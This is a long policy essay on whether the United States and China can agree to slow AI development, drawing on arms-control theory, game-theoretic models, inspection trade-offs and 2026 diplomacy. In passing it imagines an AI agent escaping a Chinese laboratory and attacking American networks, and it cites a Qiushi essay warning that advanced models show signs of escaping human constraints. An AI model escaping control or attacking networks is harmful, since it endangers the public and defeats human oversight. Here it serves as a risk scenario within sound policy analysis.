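Disagreement about *p* may be the most serious omission. Suppose American leaders put the danger at 50% and Chinese leaders put it at 5%. China would race whatever it expected the United States to do. If the Americans knew this, they would race too, even though they believed a race had an even chance of ending in catastrophe. The same would happen if Chinese leaders were just as frightened but the Americans didn't know it. Abraham and colleagues therefore think incentives will favour acceleration until rivals can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks,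 meaning that each side knows the danger and knows that the other knows it.

Roussel and colleagues believe that perceptions are moving in the right direction, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the AI summits of 2023 and 2024. (Two of the group work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.) This evidence shows that concern has spread, but it is a weak guide to how heads of government would weigh the danger against a lead over a rival. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, notes that it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to make the threat of nuclear war vivid enough for serious arms control. He is not sure that lesser scares had much effect, including the 1983 Able Archer exercise, which he says one side mistook for a sign of imminent attack. An AI accident that alarms researchers might likewise have little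 effect on heads of government.

The simple model also leaves out time. In simulations in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and is only slightly lower, at 27%, if both pause for 12 months. A deal makes a longer pause possible, because after 12 months a leader pausing alone would be overtaken. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the probability to 7%, but only if the first country's arrival ends the danger from the second country's programme. If the second programme continues regardless, the probability is 79%.

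### Why a deal both sides want can still fail

Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of Britain's navy. Britain needed it to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could seize German trade and colonies, so Germany had reason to fear them. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw a threat of invasion. Similarly, a government that builds enormous data centres only because it fears falling behind gives its rival the same fear.

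Planners can also overlook mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It favoured building after comparing the results if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did, and if both did. It did not consider the possibility that neither would build.

Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. States that can survive being cheated can wait to see what a rival does, while vulnerable ones must act on the first ambiguous sign. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country's margin of safety was large enough even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. In the model's terms, they disagreed about *L*. Anyone who believes a few months' lead in AI would be decisive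 has a very high *L* and will demand near-certainty before holding back.

The security dilemma does not fully explain why rivals fail to agree, however. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war is costly, some settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The stronger has an 80% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 70 to the stronger state and 10 to the weaker, so both would do better with any division that gives the stronger between 70 and 90. If they fight anyway, something must have prevented them from reaching such a division.

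One obstacle to a deal is private information. Leaders know more than their rivals do about their own strength and resolve, and they have reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal but can't reach it because at least one would later have an incentive to break it. In Fearon's example of preventive war, a declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state cannot credibly promise to be moderate once it is strong. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to superintelligence and concludes that a state getting close to it would create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

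A commitment problem can arise in the two-state model even between honest governments. At *p* = 20% and *G* = 10, both states would keep a deal they trusted. Suppose a breakthrough later raises the gain from racing alone to 30. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, even for a state that sincerely promised not to race. If the states foresee this, they may never sign the deal.

Successful safety research during a pause could have the same effect, because it is supposed to reduce *p*. If it brings *p* down from 20% to 8%, each state again prefers to race, although each would still lose 8 on average in a race. The parties therefore need to agree on terms for ending the pause. Otherwise, they may leave as soon as the danger is low enough to make racing attractive, even if it is still far too high to ignore.

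### Signals of good faith

Rivals have to judge each other's intentions by behaviour. Andrew Kydd's book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* treats trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state can strengthen that belief with a costly signal, a step that a state planning to cheat would be unlikely to take. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose concessions included a cut of half a million troops, announced in 1988 without a matching American promise.

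An example shows why the sacrifice matters. Suppose a state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is sincere, and needs that chance to be 67% before it can hold back. A speech about the dangers of AI leaves the estimate at 50%, since an insincere government could give one just as easily. Now suppose the rival shuts down a valuable programme, which a sincere government would do 80% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the estimate rises to 80%, which is enough for the state to hold back. If an insincere government would do it 60% of the time, the estimate rises to only 57%.

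Old enemies need more than one such signal. If the state's estimate starts at 10%, the first shutdown raises it to 31%, a second to 64% and a third to 88%, provided each is independent evidence. Karl Mueller makes a similar point in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He writes that reputations change slowly and that audiences abroad will nearly always find something that fits their existing suspicions. Racing hard undermines reassurance, but restraint may not improve impressions much.

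Showing good faith can also weaken a government's bargaining position. Weisiger observes that officials who want arms control worry about looking too eager, since a rival may then demand concessions on unrelated disputes. If American leaders convinced China that they were terrified of superintelligence, China would have more reason to expect American restraint, but also more reason to ask for concessions over Taiwan in return. Jervis also recognised this danger, and it has no easy solution.

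### Can political upheaval open the way?

Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that doubt about a rival can make a deal more likely, contrary to the intuition that negotiations should wait for relations to improve. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, the date of the earliest she could identify. That is fewer than one a year, and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her count includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so bargains between equals are even rarer.

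Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass unrest, makes outsiders less sure that a state's old policy will continue, even if nobody can tell whether the new one will be better. States that had trusted each other begin to hedge, replacing an informal understanding with a written agreement and light checks. Those that had expected bad faith from each other may risk cooperating for the first time, but only with close monitoring.

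The two-state model illustrates the second case. At *p* = 20%, a state will accept a deal if it thinks its rival's chance of complying is above 33% with monitoring, or 67% without. A state that puts the chance at 10% will therefore race either way. If a little-known leader then takes power in the rival state and the estimate rises to 40%, the first state still thinks cheating is more likely than not. It would refuse to rely on the rival's word, but would accept a deal with monitoring good enough to cut *L* to 5. Vaynman opens with the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the superpowers signed while Reagan's advisers were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

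If she is right, supporters of an AI agreement should have their terms ready for a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing, even if the new leader doesn't look friendly. This is useful advice, but such upheaval can also help end a deal. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, and a state that signs because its rival has just changed course knows that the rival may do so again.

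Uncertainty about what a rival can do also differs from uncertainty about what it wants. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of confusion about how close each country is to AGI would encourage miscalculation. A secretive new government might create both kinds of uncertainty.

Vaynman herself raises a more awkward objection. In the same collection, she and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are so entangled that adequate checks would expose too many secrets, "regardless of political conditions". If so, upheaval might make rivals willing to try a closely monitored deal, but neither could safely allow the monitoring. However, Vaynman and Volpe have in mind checks that reveal algorithms and training data, and a limit enforced by counting chips might reveal less.

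### The objection from hostile aims

David Trachtenberg, a former US defence official, thinks it is a mistake to search for better terms or better moments. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), he argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order while China and Russia want to replace it, and that these opposing aims "make meaningful arms control impossible". He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's paradox that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily reach agreements with Britain or France, but has no need for such agreements. Trachtenberg would keep talking to Beijing and Moscow but not negotiate with them.

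His main evidence is the Soviet record. American officials hoped that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would remove the Soviet Union's reason to build more offensive missiles. But the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to strike American forces came after the treaty, and the Soviets repeatedly cheated on their agreements.

Egel and Vaynman (2021) read the same history differently in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, arguing that states don't need to trust each other to negotiate, but each needs to believe that the other sees some benefit in a deal. They accept that the Soviet Union cheated, for example by building a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk, but point out that the superpowers went on to negotiate major treaties before resolving those violations. *The Purposes of Arms Control* adds that the two sides can seek different benefits. Governments have signed treaties to reduce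 weapons, to make war less tempting or to gain an advantage, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had supporters with each of these aims. A government whose rival seeks an advantage therefore has reason to read the terms carefully, but a deal could still benefit both sides.

Hostile aims make an AI agreement harder. A state that wants to overturn the international order gains more from racing alone, and its rival loses more by being left behind. If *G* is 30 instead of 10, no amount of trust can help unless the danger exceeds 30%. Trachtenberg's argument would hold completely if Chinese leaders thought the danger was well below their cutoff.

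But the Soviet comparison is weaker than it looks, because a state that secretly trains a superintelligence risks losing control of it and suffering the catastrophe along with everyone else, while a state that secretly builds extra missiles expects to keep control of them. Even a government that hopes to dominate the world has reason to avoid that catastrophe if it believes the risk is real. The Soviet record of cheating is therefore a good guide to how a rival would behave if it doubts the danger, but a much poorer guide if it fears the danger.

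## What the United States, China and others have agreed so far

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold a dialogue about its risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. According to the American side, they also agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions. A pause would require limits on how capable an AI either country may build, and none of these agreements sets such limits.

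Other governments and institutions also acted on AI that autumn, and the table includes their measures.

| Measure (2026) | Does it limit AI development? | Does it allow checks? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue, September | No | No, though officials may compare testing methods | Nobody |
| US–China incident channel, September | No | No; each side would choose what to report | Nobody, on the published wording |
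| US–China understanding on military AI, November | No, only military use | No | Nobody; neither side has published a text |
| Paris Call, November | No | It promises outside testing "where appropriate" | Nobody; six states and ten companies made promises |
| UN Secretary-General's call, November | No; it asks states to write a framework | It asks for independent oversight | Nobody |
| Tighter US chip controls, November | Only China's, by restricting its computing power | Through export licences | Companies subject to US law |
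| China's draft export controls, October | No; they restrict transfers abroad | Exporters must register in advance | Exporters of the listed technologies |

Only the export controls have legal force, and each government wrote its own without the other's consent.

### From Beijing to Washington

The Beijing meeting in May produced no signed text on AI, The Next Web noted. Trump told reporters afterwards that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". When asked what kind, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). The two countries had no standard guardrails, so his remark showed only that the subject had come up. The leaders also discussed Nvidia's H200, an AI chip that China can buy only under an American licence.

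On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out American export controls on chips and that China had not yet said whether it accepted. China accepted within a week, which is quick for a new arrangement between rivals, though this one required very little of either country.

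When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi, by contrast, said both countries had the ability and responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control".

The White House then published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both lists' passages on AI, which differ in only a few words.

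| | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the whole field "super intelligence", so the American name doesn't mean that the dialogue is about AI far more capable than humans. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese list does not use it. In a report on the November meeting by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi still speaks of artificial intelligence and only Trump speaks of super intelligence (Yang and Wang 2026,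 *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ["Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"]). The difference hardly matters in a dialogue, but in a treaty that banned superintelligence it could determine which systems the ban covered.

AI was a small part of the visit. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also covers tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. Separately, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

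The Associated Press found no major breakthroughs in any of this (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, published by ABC News, 2026). It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". An AI agreement would need that durability to outlast the two leaders' good relations. So far the two governments have been cautious about long commitments, and at the same summit they extended their trade truce by only two months.

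### What the dialogue is for, and whether it has met

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. China has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

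The exchange on testing could be the most useful part because it could narrow any disagreement about how great the danger is. If American and Chinese officials ran the same tests and saw the same alarming results, they would have a shared reason to hold back. But a good test of whether a model can attack computer networks also reveals something about how to attack them, so each side may share only its less sensitive methods.

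It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Xinhua's reports on the leaders' meeting two days later do not mention a session, and neither does Reuters' account of what Bessent said on his return. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the planned session.

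A missed date would be a bad sign, though talks have stalled before. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but they held no second round before President Biden left office. Starting a dialogue is easy, so continued meetings between the same officials would be better evidence of political will than the announcement.

### The incident channel

A warning could stop one country's accident from looking like an attack. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began breaking into American networks. If Beijing told Washington within the hour, American officials would have a reason not to retaliate. But they would also learn that a Chinese developer had a dangerous model and poor security, so Chinese officials might prefer to wait, hoping to deal with the problem quietly.

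The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 only after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Within months, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which specifies which accidents a party must report and what details it must give. The AI channel has no published equivalent. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes noted that public statements still didn't identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

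These gaps matter more for AI than they did for reactors. An AI accident inside a laboratory leaves no radiation for a neighbour to detect, so the channel depends on whoever had the accident to report it honestly. It also can't expose cheating, because a government secretly training a forbidden model would not report it. In terms of the trust threshold, the channel lowers the risk of a misunderstanding but does little to protect a state whose rival breaks an agreement.

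A call in a crisis also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency, and the refused call supports their argument.

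Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow agreed on that hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. But they had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, so the hotline is better evidence that a frightening crisis can produce several agreements at once than that one agreement leads to another.

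### Shenzhen and military AI

The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced the only new understanding about what AI may do. Bessent described it on CNBC the next day, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He gave more than one version. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

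These are quite different rules. If an officer ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the first version would forbid this and the last would allow it. Inspectors would struggle to enforce either, since a drone that needs a human's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other.

China has not publicly confirmed any version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the report doesn't mention military decisions. Yang and Wang's longer Chinese report doesn't mention them either. On 28 November, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

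China may still have agreed to the new understanding. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the understanding would extend that principle to other military action. Both governments have good reason to want such a rule, because neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. That separation probably made the understanding possible, but it also makes it a poor guide to whether either side would accept a rule that put it at a disadvantage in the AI race.

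A second reported agreement from Shenzhen is more doubtful. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance is an aggregator, and neither Xinhua's nor Reuters's account of the meeting mentions such an agreement. Its quotations may also have been through translation, since its wording of Trump's summit speech differs from Bloomberg's. The remark is therefore unconfirmed. If Trump did make it, the agreement he described supports having some limit but does not set one.

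The broader mood in Shenzhen was fairly warm. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements that day on energy and nuclear risks despite their divisions over Ukraine, Iran and trade, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). This supports the view that governments can make deals without trusting each other much. Trump and Xi will have another chance in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs seem likely to take up much of their time, though.

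### Chips, copied models and export controls

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. On his return, Bessent defended the policy, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said China's own chips were probably many years behind.

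A government that regards its lead as its main protection will find a pause hard to accept. Chip controls could help a later agreement, since Washington could offer to relax them in return for limits or inspections. But the September talks excluded them, so the two sides were not discussing the concession China might value most.

The controls may also make an agreement harder to enforce. Bessent reported that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry. If China learns to make good chips without the foreign firms that chip-tracking plans rely on, inspectors will know much less about how many chips it has.

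The United States and China also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique in talks that July.

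The accusation has made American officials more suspicious, but it is weak evidence of whether China would keep a treaty. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. The Chinese companies may have broken a contract, but China had made no promise to the United States about distillation. The dispute probably does more harm by suggesting an alternative to a deal. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, and anyone who believes this may prefer to block the copying and stay ahead.

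China has also begun to restrict its own exports. On 16 October it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

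These controls may help Beijing learn what each Chinese developer is building, though they don't slow Chinese AI. Beijing would need that information before it could enforce a limit. An export register would be a modest start, because it covers only firms that send technology abroad.

ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) cited analysts who thought that AI posed a shared risk to the United States and China but that competition threatened their cooperation. The two governments have put much more political effort into competing than into cooperating. Companies lose sales when Washington restricts chips, but the dialogue on AI has not yet caused anyone any losses.

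### How each government describes the danger

Trump's public position on AI risk changed considerably. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Ten days later he hosted the summit that set up a dialogue on those risks. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

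By early November, Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). In a speech on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

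The difference between the September and early November remarks matters because a president who thinks the danger is a hoax will not bargain over it, while one who fears falling behind might accept a limit that applied equally to China, if monitoring could show that China was obeying it. Negotiators could at least try to meet that condition. But Trump can drop it as quickly as he adopted it, and a limit on training runs would surely count as robust regulation.

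Chinese statements have been more consistent. Xi called for human control of AI in both September and November. This is easy to ask for, because every government, even one racing to develop AI, wants to control its own systems. Xi has not publicly offered to slow Chinese development to keep that control. China also has less to lose from calling for caution, since it is behind.

*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warns that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative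 outlet.

The essay is evidence that China's leaders give at least some thought to loss of control, since the party would be unlikely to let its main theory journal publish such a warning if the leadership considered the idea ridiculous. It doesn't show that they would give up much to avoid the danger, but restrictions on Chinese companies may be coming. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If those standards force a leading Chinese developer to delay a model, American officials will find the delay more persuasive than the essay.

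### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security without the United States or China. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limit on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

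The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. No group of states could enforce a pause without the American and Chinese governments. The Call still has some practical value because the American companies that signed it develop many of the most capable models and could accept outside testers without waiting for the US government. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when to accept them, and a company that finds testing too slow can stop without breaking any law.

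On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Such oversight would go beyond anything in the Paris Call or the US–China statements, but a Secretary-General cannot require states to negotiate, and a year is very short for negotiating a worldwide framework. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to persuade the United States and China to accept oversight that neither has publicly offered the other.

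## Why states refuse intrusive inspection

A state that intends to keep an AI agreement might still refuse to let a rival inspect its programme. Inspectors looking for forbidden work also learn how a site is guarded and how well it runs, which a rival can use. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) notes that monitoring agencies dislike calling their work intelligence collection, although practitioners and scholars both at least partly recognise the connection.

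In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom negotiate limits on arms, when they could often reach the same balance of power that way without the expense of arming. Military spending came to $2.7 trillion worldwide in 2016, or about 2.2% of world output. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can show that it isn't cheating by letting the other side inspect. They therefore try to explain why states so rarely allow inspection.

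One explanation for why states refuse intrusive inspection is the transparency–security trade-off, in which access good enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets a rival can exploit. The same trade-off underlies Vaynman and Volpe's worry that AI sits in a "dead zone" for arms control.

### A floor and a ceiling

Inspectors need enough access to deter cheating, though this is less than they would need for certainty. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) cites a standard from the American negotiator Paul Nitze, under which monitoring need only detect cheating early enough to respond before the cheater gains a strategic advantage.

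States also limit how much inspectors can learn. If inspectors learn too much, their government may gain more by using the knowledge to attack or to speed up its own build-up than by keeping the deal. Because that government cannot credibly promise not to do so (a commitment problem), the inspected state refuses access beyond a certain level. If verifying compliance requires more access than that, no level of access works, even if both governments want a deal.

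Even a state with nothing to hide has a reason to keep inspectors out. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman point out that, without a deal, both states in their model know that the one that can arm will do so. That state still refuses monitoring, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of cheating, although rivals often treat it as proof.

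### The condition for a deal without inspectors

In the model, two states repeatedly divide something they both want. State B can try to build new arms. State A can respond with arms of its own, sanctions or war. Under a deal, A gives B a better share and B does not arm. If there are no inspectors, A relies on unilateral monitoring, meaning its own satellites, spies and intercepts. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal of this kind is possible if and only if

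*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλ*(*W* − *V*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *δ* is the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one, and is less than 1.
- *λ* is the probability that one round's attempt to arm succeeds.
- *τ* is the probability that A detects an attempt by its own means.
- *S* is the surplus, or how much more the two states have to share under the deal than if it collapses.
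- *k* is what one attempt costs B.
- *W* is what B can get once it has the new arms.
- *V* is what B gets if A catches it and ends the deal.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus the cost. The left-hand side is the most that B can lose. A can reward B for complying with no more than the surplus, and can withdraw that reward only after detecting the attempt or seeing the finished arms.

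Suppose *δ* is 0.9, *λ* and *k* are both 0.1, *S* is 0.53 and new arms would improve B's position by 4. The temptation is then 0.26, and A must detect about half of all attempts. If the arms improved B's position by only 2.5, detecting 18% would be enough. These figures are illustrative, but the same relationship leads Coe and Vaynman to expect that a limit of a hundred nuclear warheads would need looser monitoring than a total ban, because one extra warhead matters much less to a rival that already has a hundred.

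In the model, two states will make a deal without inspectors if and only if unilateral monitoring is good enough to deter cheating, given how strong the temptation is. Where it falls short, they will make a deal with inspectors if and only if the trade-off between transparency and security is mild enough that the inspection needed to deter cheating is no more than they can safely allow. If inspection would reveal nothing useful in a conflict, they will always make a deal, even with imperfect monitoring.

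The claim that harmless inspection always leads to a deal holds no matter how strong the temptation to cheat is. Even if B could quickly build a decisive weapon, A would see the attempt at once and be no worse off than without a deal. Until then, both would save the money they would otherwise spend on arms.

This reasoning applies less well to AI because arming is purely an expense in the model, whereas AI development also earns money and produces useful technology. Two states that stop may therefore have a smaller surplus to share, or none. Leaders who think the danger is small would still have reason to refuse, as in the simpler model of two rivals.

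An AI agreement would also need each side to inspect the other. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that both arm and both monitor, and find that a severe trade-off for either one is enough to prevent a deal.

### A worked example

A simpler calculation shows how the floor and the ceiling interact. Suppose a state gains 60 if it cheats undetected and loses 40 if inspectors catch it. Cheating then yields 60(1 − *d*) − 40*d* on average, where *d* is the probability of detection. This average falls to zero when *d* is 60%. If the probability of detection equals the level of access, the floor is 60% access.

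The deal is worth 20 to the state under inspection. If full access would expose secrets worth 25, the state will accept at most 80% access, which exposes secrets worth 20. If full access would expose secrets worth 50, the state will accept at most 40%.

| Value of the secrets that full access exposes | Least access that deters cheating | Most access the state accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | 80% | A deal is possible at 60–80% access |
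| 50 | 60% | 40% | No deal is possible |

Several changes could make the deal in the lower row possible. If satellites alone detected 30% of cheating and inspectors added another 30%, the secrets lost would be worth 15 and the state would accept. If the penalty for getting caught were 90 instead of 40, the floor would fall to 40% and a deal would just be possible. The other side could also pay the state an extra 10, raising the value of the deal to 30 and the ceiling to 60%.

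The example is greatly simplified. Detection need not increase in proportion to access, since one visit to the right building may reveal more than free entry to all the others. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the ceiling depends on what the inspecting state could gain by exploiting what it learns. Payment is therefore less promising than it looks, because the same secrets that lead the inspected state to ask for more also let the inspecting state profit by exploiting them instead of paying.

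### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution required Iraq to declare its weapons programmes in full and to admit inspectors from UNSCOM, a special UN commission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to the Arms Control Association, the resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the end of sanctions to disarmament. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996 and had no weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003.

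Coe and Vaynman explain that even the minimum inspection needed to verify Iraq's disarmament was extensive. Iraq had possessed chemical and biological weapons, had come close to building a nuclear one, and still had the experts to start again. It was also good at hiding its work. Outsiders learned of some of its nuclear work and most of its biological programme only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. In 2002, American intelligence relied almost entirely on presumption when it concluded that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. Analysts expected Iraq to conceal its work, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them.

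Saddam Hussein's Iraq would accept only limited inspection because the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam, so inspectors who questioned its staff about weapons could also learn how he was kept safe. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites connected to his security. On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials thought he was hiding weapons.

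Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, the United States could have satisfied itself and avoided the war. This seems too confident. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them into palaces. They reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States still invaded in March 2003. American officials had also made clear by 1997 that disarmament alone would not end sanctions, which removed much of Iraq's reward for complying. The trade-off explains very well why Iraq blocked particular buildings, but it only partly explains the war.

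### Limits on warships but not on armies or aircraft

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. They also discussed armies and air forces, but reached no agreement on either.

A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard where spies and journalists could see it. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies could not detect a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty considered this marginal. The naval treaties therefore needed no inspectors, and they restrained competition in large warships until political change in Germany and Japan undid them in the mid-1930s.

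Armies and aircraft were much harder to judge from outside. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly by calling up more men, and a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have told the difference. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French, who tended to be strict, admitted it had worked. France insisted on similar supervision for any new limits on land or air forces.

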